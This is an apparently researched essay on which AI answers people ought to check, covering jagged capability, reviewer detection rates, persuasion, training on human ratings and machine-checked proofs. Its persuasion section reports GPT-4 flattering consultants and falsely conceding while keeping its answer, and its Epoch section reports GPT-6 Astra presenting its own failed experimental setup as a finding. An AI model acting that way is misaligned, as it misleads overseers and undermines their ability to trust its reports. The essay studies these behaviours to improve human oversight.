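A longer version of the argument, Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model can do, and it has to guess across the gaps between them. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average they experience is

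$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

When a user's tasks could fall anywhere in a model's range, they are more likely to land in a wide gap in its abilities than a narrow one. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A test that counts every gap once, whatever its width, will make the model look safer than it is for that user.

The full model puts tasks on a line and makes the right answer wander randomly from one task to the next. The AI knows the answers at scattered points and estimates the rest from its two nearest neighbours. For a task at distance $a$ from one known point and $b$ from the other, the uncertainty of its estimate is

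$$\sigma^2 = \frac{ab}{a+b}$$

The uncertainty, $\sigma^2$, is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two neighboring ones. Gans gives an answer a value of $1-\sigma^2/q$, where $q$ is the level of uncertainty above which the user is better off not using the AI. This level is higher when mistakes do little harm or are easy to check. With $\lambda$ known points per unit of distance, placed at random, the average uncertainty over all tasks is $1/(3\lambda)$, twice the average within a gap of average length. A user who can't tell which tasks are near a known point should use the AI only if $q$ is at least $1/(3\lambda)$.

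Finding out where a model errs helps most when the model is mediocre or the stakes are high, and hardly helps once the model is good enough for the job. When the average uncertainty is exactly $q$, a user who doesn't know where the model errs gains nothing from the AI on average. A user who knows the uncertainty of each answer, and relies only on the good ones, gains about 0.34 by Gans's formula, roughly a third of the value of perfectly certain answers. When the average uncertainty is a third of $q$, the user without this knowledge gains 0.67 and the user with it gains 0.68.

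Gans also uses the bridge to explain why better models keep producing surprising failures. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. Similarly, if a new model halves the error rate on both easy and hard answers, $V$ halves for both and the order of checks stays the same. A user who was checking the wrong kind of answer is still doing so, though each hour spent that way now does half as much harm.

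This model scatters the gaps at random, regardless of what people find hard, so it explains how a user can run into unexpected errors but gives no reason to look for them among easy tasks. How useful it is to someone using a real chatbot also depends on the gaps keeping their relative sizes, and a developer may well fix one weakness but not another.

### What current models get right

The best models can now easily do some of the work that people find hardest. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared 12 junior accountants with Claude Opus 5 on four well-defined accounting tasks. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Barton works for Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in such comparisons.

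These tasks are clearly hard for people, so somebody going by difficulty would check them first. Twenty perfect attempts don't show that this is a mistake, because by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as 15%, and repeated attempts at four tasks are weak evidence about a fifth. But an accountant who needed an hour to check each answer would be spending that time where errors seem to be uncommon.

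Models have also caught up on some tests that people find easy. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts it in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. People had often cited tests in this series as something humans do easily and AI does badly.

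The same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests work on a computer. OpenAI recommends the model for chores such as filling out online forms and updating customer records, and a form is far quicker to check than research mathematics. The scores aren't error rates on a user's own work. If they were, a computer task would be about fourteen times as likely to go wrong as a mathematics problem. But testers choose tasks difficult enough to separate one model from another, and those in OSWorld 2.0 took the model around 40 minutes each, so updating one customer record is probably much less likely to go wrong than these tests.

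Other evidence suggests that particular abilities remain weak. *Artificial Effort* found recent models worse at counting zeros than at adding small numbers. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight groups of abilities for several AI systems, including two Gemini 3 models. Language and memory for facts were among the strongest in most systems. Planning actions and object permanence were among the weakest. Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, which people acquire as babies. But the profiles compare a system's abilities with one another, so its weakest ability could still be good enough for most of what users ask of it.

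*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) sets out rules for deciding whether a person or an AI should answer a question. The AI answers by default, but the exceptions include questions that only require carefully following a defined procedure and questions about what people would find funny or appropriate. Neither kind looks hard, so a user who checks only the hard-looking answers would miss both. However, the rules are based on whether people or the AI do better on a question, and an AI can do worse than people and still be right nearly every time.

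### Unfinished work and open-ended tasks

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Epoch found that none of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the standard it expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

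Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of the October tasks if a person had submitted it, even though the work met 65% of the requirements. For work like this, $p$ is close to 100%. If that were true of the hard answers in the property manager's pile, a minute spent checking them would catch 0.05 errors, even at ten minutes a check. That is slightly more than the 0.0475 from a minute on easy answers, so the hard answers would come first. This is probably the best current evidence for checking the demanding work first.

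The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgment or inferring a pattern from examples. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The result was too cluttered to be useful, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. The models did very well on Mercor's accounting tasks, which were long and hard for people but well defined. Whether a task has a clear right answer may therefore predict these models' failures better than how hard the task is for people. The rules that assign careful procedures to humans don't fit this pattern neatly. Perhaps models do well on a defined task when they can write a program for it, and less well when they must carry out the steps themselves.

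A simple task can also come off the list. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. "Most of the time" is still far below 99.5%. Someone who knows the data can judge a basic chart at a glance, and when $c$ is a few seconds, even a small error rate justifies a look.

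### Simple errors in difficult work

It may be a mistake to choose what to check by the difficulty of the whole answer, because difficult work contains easy steps. In one of the Epoch tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Its report presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The hard part was planning and interpreting the experiment, and a reviewer who concentrated on that might have discussed the finding at length without checking the output limit.

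In another example, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on October 6, 2026, with results on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Keeping track of signs in advanced mathematics can be difficult, even though a sign error sounds elementary. The withdrawals don't show that anybody had checked the wrong parts, and three in 722 is not an error rate, since it counts only problems found within a day. They do show how $L$ can differ between steps. A mistake in a step that other work builds on does more damage than the same mistake at the end of a proof, so that step deserves an earlier check even if it looks routine.

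*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies how easy and hard steps are related inside a neural network. The network saw a series of boards, each holding records that add up to five sums. Its harder job was to predict the next board, which depended on one of those sums and on a hidden state carried over from earlier boards. While learning to predict, the network learned to work out the sums only unevenly, and this explained part of its failures at prediction. The task is tiny and artificial, so the result doesn't show how often chatbots fail this way, but it makes it plausible that some failures on hard questions begin with an easy step.

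Advice can also fail by leaving out something simple. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tax work, describes a homeowner who moved out in August 2024 and asked whether to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. The seller had to have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale to qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. An agent correctly concluded that either date would qualify, but didn't mention that the seller would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through and took another year. Anyone who knows the rule can work out that date in a few seconds. A seller could spend an hour checking the agent's conclusion, find it correct, and still not learn about the deadline.

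## Does a check catch the error, and what follows for oversight?

A user can pick the right answer to check and still miss the error in it. The property manager's example used invented figures for how often a check finds an error, but the real chance depends partly on how people check. A landlord who doubts a chatbot's reading of a lease clause could study the court cases, read a few passages that a search tool picked out, or just ask the chatbot if it is sure.

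### Asking the chatbot if it is sure

Asking the model about its answer takes the least effort, but it worked badly in the brand case that BCG consultants did with GPT-4. Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, for example by asking for a justification or pointing out an inconsistency. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how the replies changed as the consultants pressed harder. At first GPT-4 produced more statistics to support its recommendation. Its replies then offered apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Consultants who kept going got a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

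Some of these replies could have made a check look successful. GPT-4 sometimes apologized for an error but described it as minor, or told a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" while keeping its original conclusion. Someone who found one error and got an apology might well have assumed the rest was correct.

Published accounts give different sizes for the study, probably because they count different groups. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants, which is the number who had GPT-4 in the brand case. Walsh, who quotes the researchers, gives 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, and describes the 72 as those who tried to validate GPT-4's output. The prompts probably came from all 244 consultants, at about 18 each, because 72 people would have needed to write 60 each in sessions that averaged less than half an hour. Skills4Good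 AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a training company's blog post, counts 132 challenges, which would be fewer than two for each of the 72. That figure is less certain because Walsh doesn't give it. If 72 is right, about 70% of the consultants with GPT-4 never challenged it in the chat, though they may have checked its work in other ways.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023. He also objects that the case may have no correct answer, and that a business student might then defend a recommendation just as firmly. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker because the case's designers intended one brand to be right, and 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose it.

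A bigger limitation is that these accounts don't compare how GPT-4 defended right and wrong answers. A firm defence should reassure the consultant only if the model defends its right answers more often than its wrong ones.

A model that backs down can be just as hard to interpret. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* reports on long conversations with seven now-old models. Four, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected their errors whenever they got a second chance. But some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, and all seven were more easily misled on obscure topics. A landlord whose chatbot reverses its answer about an obscure clause can't tell whether it corrected a mistake or gave in to pushback.

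*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which newer AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes something similar in the consultants' chats, where GPT-4 gave people large amounts of data they hadn't asked for.

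Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, not checking, but a large amount of information makes checking harder. Suppose the landlord questions one clause and the chatbot replies with ten more court cases. At three minutes each, looking them up would take the whole half hour and might not settle the original question.

People can also follow bad advice when one option is plainly better. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, so that no taste for risk could justify the worse one. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of participants who chose that fund by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The effect was just as large when participants knew that the chatbot came from a bank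 with an interest in their choice. The experiment shows how far a chatbot can sway people, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary assistants, which have no instruction to promote a particular fund.

Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat. That removes the argument with the chatbot, but people then need some other evidence to look at.

### Three kinds of evidence for the same answer

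Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence that software could show beside an AI's answer. Their 162 participants read a table of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The table had five entries for each article, such as the location of the study, the threats to the animal and the main finding. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. The researchers created the wrong entries by asking a model for plausible but incorrect answers, then editing them to match the right ones in form and detail.

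Each participant could open one kind of evidence, assigned at random:

- the full article;
- the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, picked by an ordinary search method;
- an explanation written by a language model.

The published results give the share of judgments that were right and the share of answers that people accepted. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, these two figures are enough to estimate $d$, the share of wrong answers that people caught:

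$$d = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance}}{2 \times 0.3}$$

Accuracy and acceptance both count the right answers that people accepted, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers. The last two rows of the table use this estimate.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
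| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong (estimate) | 11% | 9% | 21% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people with explanations caught only about half as many errors as people with paragraphs. They also accepted 98% of the right answers, compared with about 84%, which offset the errors they missed, so overall accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

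Skipping the check can't explain most of these missed errors. The researchers excluded any article for which a participant had not opened the evidence, or had opened the paragraphs or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. People with explanations mostly looked at the evidence and accepted the wrong answer anyway. They were also as confident in their judgments as the other two groups, with averages between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in all three.

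Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer. Sometimes it explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model that looked for mistakes, or argued both for and against each answer, might have done less harm. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations that argued both sides reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it.

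They also suggest a more general reason for the difference. Software that finds relevant information leaves the decision to the person, while software that recommends a decision gives them less reason to think about the evidence. A wrong maze route visibly crossed a wall, but if researchers used camera traps, a fluent paragraph about why they used drones has no visible flaw.

Explanations were quicker to read, but that doesn't seem to make up for the missed errors, even when time is short. Dividing the share of errors caught by the time per judgment gives a rough rate for each group. In a minute spent on wrong answers, people would catch about 0.96 errors with either explanations or the full article, and about 1.5 with paragraphs. These rates are rough because the researchers timed only the judgments that were right, but they suggest that explanations saved time mainly by making people's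 checks less thorough.

The groups were about equally accurate on single facts, such as where a study took place. But on lists and summaries, which take more reading to check, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the full article and accepted far more answers. The researchers suggest that when checking is difficult, people may accept the AI's answer to avoid the effort, much as Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict. People with paragraphs had the opposite tendency, perhaps because they rejected answers that the paragraphs didn't fully support. This analysis was exploratory. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the data, and professionals might be harder to mislead.

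### Showing where the AI is unsure

Another way to help is to show people which parts of an answer are doubtful. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the uncertainty estimates came from GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the answers. The researchers asked the model for a percentage as a single score for the whole answer. For step-by-step scores, they had it divide the answer into a main claim and arguments for or against that claim, then rate each one. The word-by-word display showed words in darker red the less probable the model had rated them while writing.

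The displays seem to have helped some people check the AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones. People who saw a single score said they had searched the web for roughly half of the questions the AI got wrong and four in ten of those it got right. People who saw scores for each step opened fewer links than people without a display, but they opened links and searched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Checking didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers for people who saw no scores or saw a score for each word.

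But the displays did not help people get more questions right. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. It was highest without a display, but the differences were not significant. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people ended up with the right answer about half the time or slightly less, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers.

The difficulty of the questions may explain this, because laypeople could find a relevant medical page and still not know what to conclude from it. The scores may also have contributed. The researchers didn't select answers with especially good scores, and they note that models are often overconfident about wrong answers. Someone who sees a low uncertainty score on a false statement has less reason to check it than someone who sees no score.

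Seeing scores for the whole answer or for each step also made people less confident in their own final answers. On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 4.09 with whole-answer scores and 3.96 with step scores, compared with 4.25 for people without a display. The extra doubt was reasonable, since about a third of everyone's answers were wrong, but it didn't lead people to the right answers.

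### Can a model predict its own failures?

Better scores would require a model to identify where it is likely to fail. Even GPT-5 can't do this reliably, according to The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand where human learners struggle*. The article describes *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which more than 20 models estimated how hard exam questions are for students. The researchers compared the estimates with results from real students in medicine, English and mathematics.

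The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model's predictions and the students' results rank the questions' difficulty identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. GPT-5 scored 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1, which scored 0.44. Combining the predictions of 14 models raised the correlation to about 0.66. Asking models to answer as a weak student hardly helped, because they kept getting the questions right. On the US medical licensing exam, most models easily answered the questions that students failed most often.

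According to The Decoder, models were barely more likely to get a question wrong if they had rated it as hard. This is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it sounds, because the researchers had asked the models how hard the questions would be for students. A model could correctly rate a question as hard for students and still answer it easily. If people and models find different things hard, we would expect the ratings to correlate only weakly with the model's own errors. A direct test would ask each model how likely its own answer is to be right, as Villavicencio and colleagues did with a much weaker model than GPT-5.

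The result still matters for designers of software that chooses which answers a person should review. If the software asks a model which questions are difficult and sends those answers to the reviewer, it is checking by apparent difficulty on the user's behalf. Li and colleagues found that models are poor judges of what people find hard, and that those judgments did little to predict where the models themselves would fail. The reviewer would get answers that seem carefully chosen but may contain few of the errors.

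### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Many organizations rely on a person to approve AI output before anyone acts on it. How much that approval is worth depends on the errors the person would have caught. If $d$ is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer catches and $a$ is the share of right answers that the reviewer accepts, then

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{1-d}{a}$$

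A reviewer who approves everything has a $d$ of 0 and an $a$ of 1, so the approval leaves the odds of an error unchanged. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, 30% of answers were wrong before review. Approval cut the chance of an error to about 9% when the reviewer had the three paragraphs, but only to about 21% when the reviewer had an AI explanation, although both reviewers would have been equally confident in approving.

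The value $d$ combines the chance that the reviewer looks at an answer with the chance that they recognize an error when they see it. A reviewer who catches 20% of errors might be checking one answer in five and recognizing every error in it, or checking every answer and recognizing only a fifth of the errors. More time would help the first reviewer, but the second needs better evidence, more expertise or a different task.

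A single value of $d$ can also hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose a firm's AI writes 1,000 letters, of which 50 contain a wrong date and another 50 misread the law. The reviewer reads every letter and catches 90% of the wrong dates but only 10% of the legal errors. The approved letters then contain five wrong dates and 45 legal errors, while the firm's records list the 45 wrong dates and five legal errors that the reviewer caught. A manager who relies on those records would conclude that the AI often gets dates wrong but rarely misreads the law.

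Such records show what the reviewer is good at finding as much as what the AI gets wrong. Random sampling doesn't remove this problem, because whoever checks the sample still has to recognize the errors. A firm can measure a reviewer's $d$ by adding known errors to the work being reviewed, as Irons and colleagues did, but the result applies only to errors that resemble the ones it planted.

Adding a second reviewer helps most when the two miss different errors. If each catches 60% of the errors, 16% get past both when their misses are independent, and 40% when they miss exactly the same ones. Walsh recommends "judge agents", which are AI systems that criticize the output of other AI systems. They avoid the problem of a tired or flattered reviewer, but a judge built on a model similar to the one it checks may miss the same errors. In the study by Li and colleagues, the models' estimates of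 difficulty agreed with one another more than with the students' results, which is a reason to test for shared errors before relying on a judge.

### When approval decides how a model learns

Developers also use human approval to train models. In a common method, people rate or compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they preferred. If raters can't recognize an error, a wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one. Training on those ratings doesn't discourage the error, and may reward whatever made it hard to see.

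Irons and colleagues did not train a model, but their figures give an idea of the size of this effect. People with the full article accepted about 91% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones. If acceptance were the reward, being right would raise a model's chance of reward by 65 percentage points. People with explanations accepted about 98% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, which would reduce that gain to 39 points.

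Acceptance of wrong answers was about 33 points higher among people who saw a written justification than among people who saw the article. Correcting the error would raise acceptance by about twice as much. Training a model on these ratings would therefore give it a substantial incentive to justify its answers well, whether or not they are right. Raters who check answers against the source would weaken that incentive, but they take almost twice as long.

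Developers who use human ratings to compare models can also rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose that in 100 answers, one model makes 10 obvious errors and another makes 15 subtle ones. If raters catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, they will count 9 errors for the first model and 3 for the second, so the second will look more reliable even though it made more errors.

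Raux's idea of training models to avoid mistakes that damage trust carries a similar risk. If the ratings penalize only errors that people notice, user complaints will fall faster than the error rate. Developers can avoid part of the problem by using tasks with an answer key or a program that tests the result, since neither depends on how convincing an answer sounds. But many questions people ask have no answer key, such as whether a lease clause would hold up in court.

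### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used to hire people or judge whether they should get credit. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to automatically rely, or rely too much, on a system's output.

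As adopted, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, or August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Anyone who has to comply will need to check which date is currently in force.

Awareness of automation bias could make a reviewer more willing to check, but it doesn't make errors easier to recognize. The BCG consultants who had been warned about GPT-4 still did worse than those without AI. Many participants in the medical experiment looked things up because they knew AI makes mistakes, but the group still missed about half of the wrong answers.

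The broader requirement of effective oversight is more demanding, because a person who can't detect a system's errors isn't overseeing it effectively. A company could take this requirement seriously by measuring how many planted errors its reviewers catch, and by giving them the source documents as well as the AI's justification. The Act doesn't set a minimum detection rate.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate confirmation makes sense because a reviewer who sees a colleague's decision may simply agree with it. But two people who separately check the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake.

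### Proofs that software can check

Mathematics offers a very different way to check AI output. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result. Lean, a system introduced in 2013, reduces this problem by letting mathematicians write proofs as code that a computer can check. Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow by fixed rules from the definitions, assumptions and earlier steps.

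In *Lean: Machine-Checked Proofs as Infrastructure for AI and Science*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the part users have to trust is a small piece of software called the kernel. People can also export a proof and check it with a separate program, in case the kernel has a fault. One of de Moura's examples is a problem for which the mathematician Paul Erdős offered a $1,000 prize. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon resolved it and used ChatGPT to write the proof in Lean. The kernel checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to decide whether to trust ChatGPT's reasoning.

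A reviewer's chance of catching an error in ordinary AI output depends on how hard the step is, how tired the reviewer is and how well the text reads. None of these affects the kernel. It checks a trivial step as strictly as a difficult one, so no error gets through because a step looked too easy to need checking. Extra argument from a model doesn't get a faulty proof accepted either.

But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement in the code. People must still confirm that this statement is the one they meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody writes this in Lean but mistakenly defines "prime" to mean "odd". The statement is now trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept a proof of it, and the file would appear to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

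An error in a definition can be much harder to spot. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. A reader who expects −2 will misunderstand any statement that depends on this. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them and the proof is worthless.

In an ordinary proof, a reviewer would probably spend most of their time on the difficult argument in the middle. Once Lean has accepted the proof, the reviewer can skip that argument, so the usual reason for checking what looks hard no longer applies. They should instead read the statement and its definitions, which may look routine. These are usually much shorter, and de Moura says that formal mathematics is easier to read than to write and that readers can click through to inspect each definition. Another advantage of definitions from a shared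 library is that many other mathematicians have used them.

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no formal statement that software could check. Even when part of a task can be stated formally, the same gap remains between what the software checks and what the user wanted. For example, a spreadsheet can add five repair bills correctly, but the total will still be wrong if the landlord received six.
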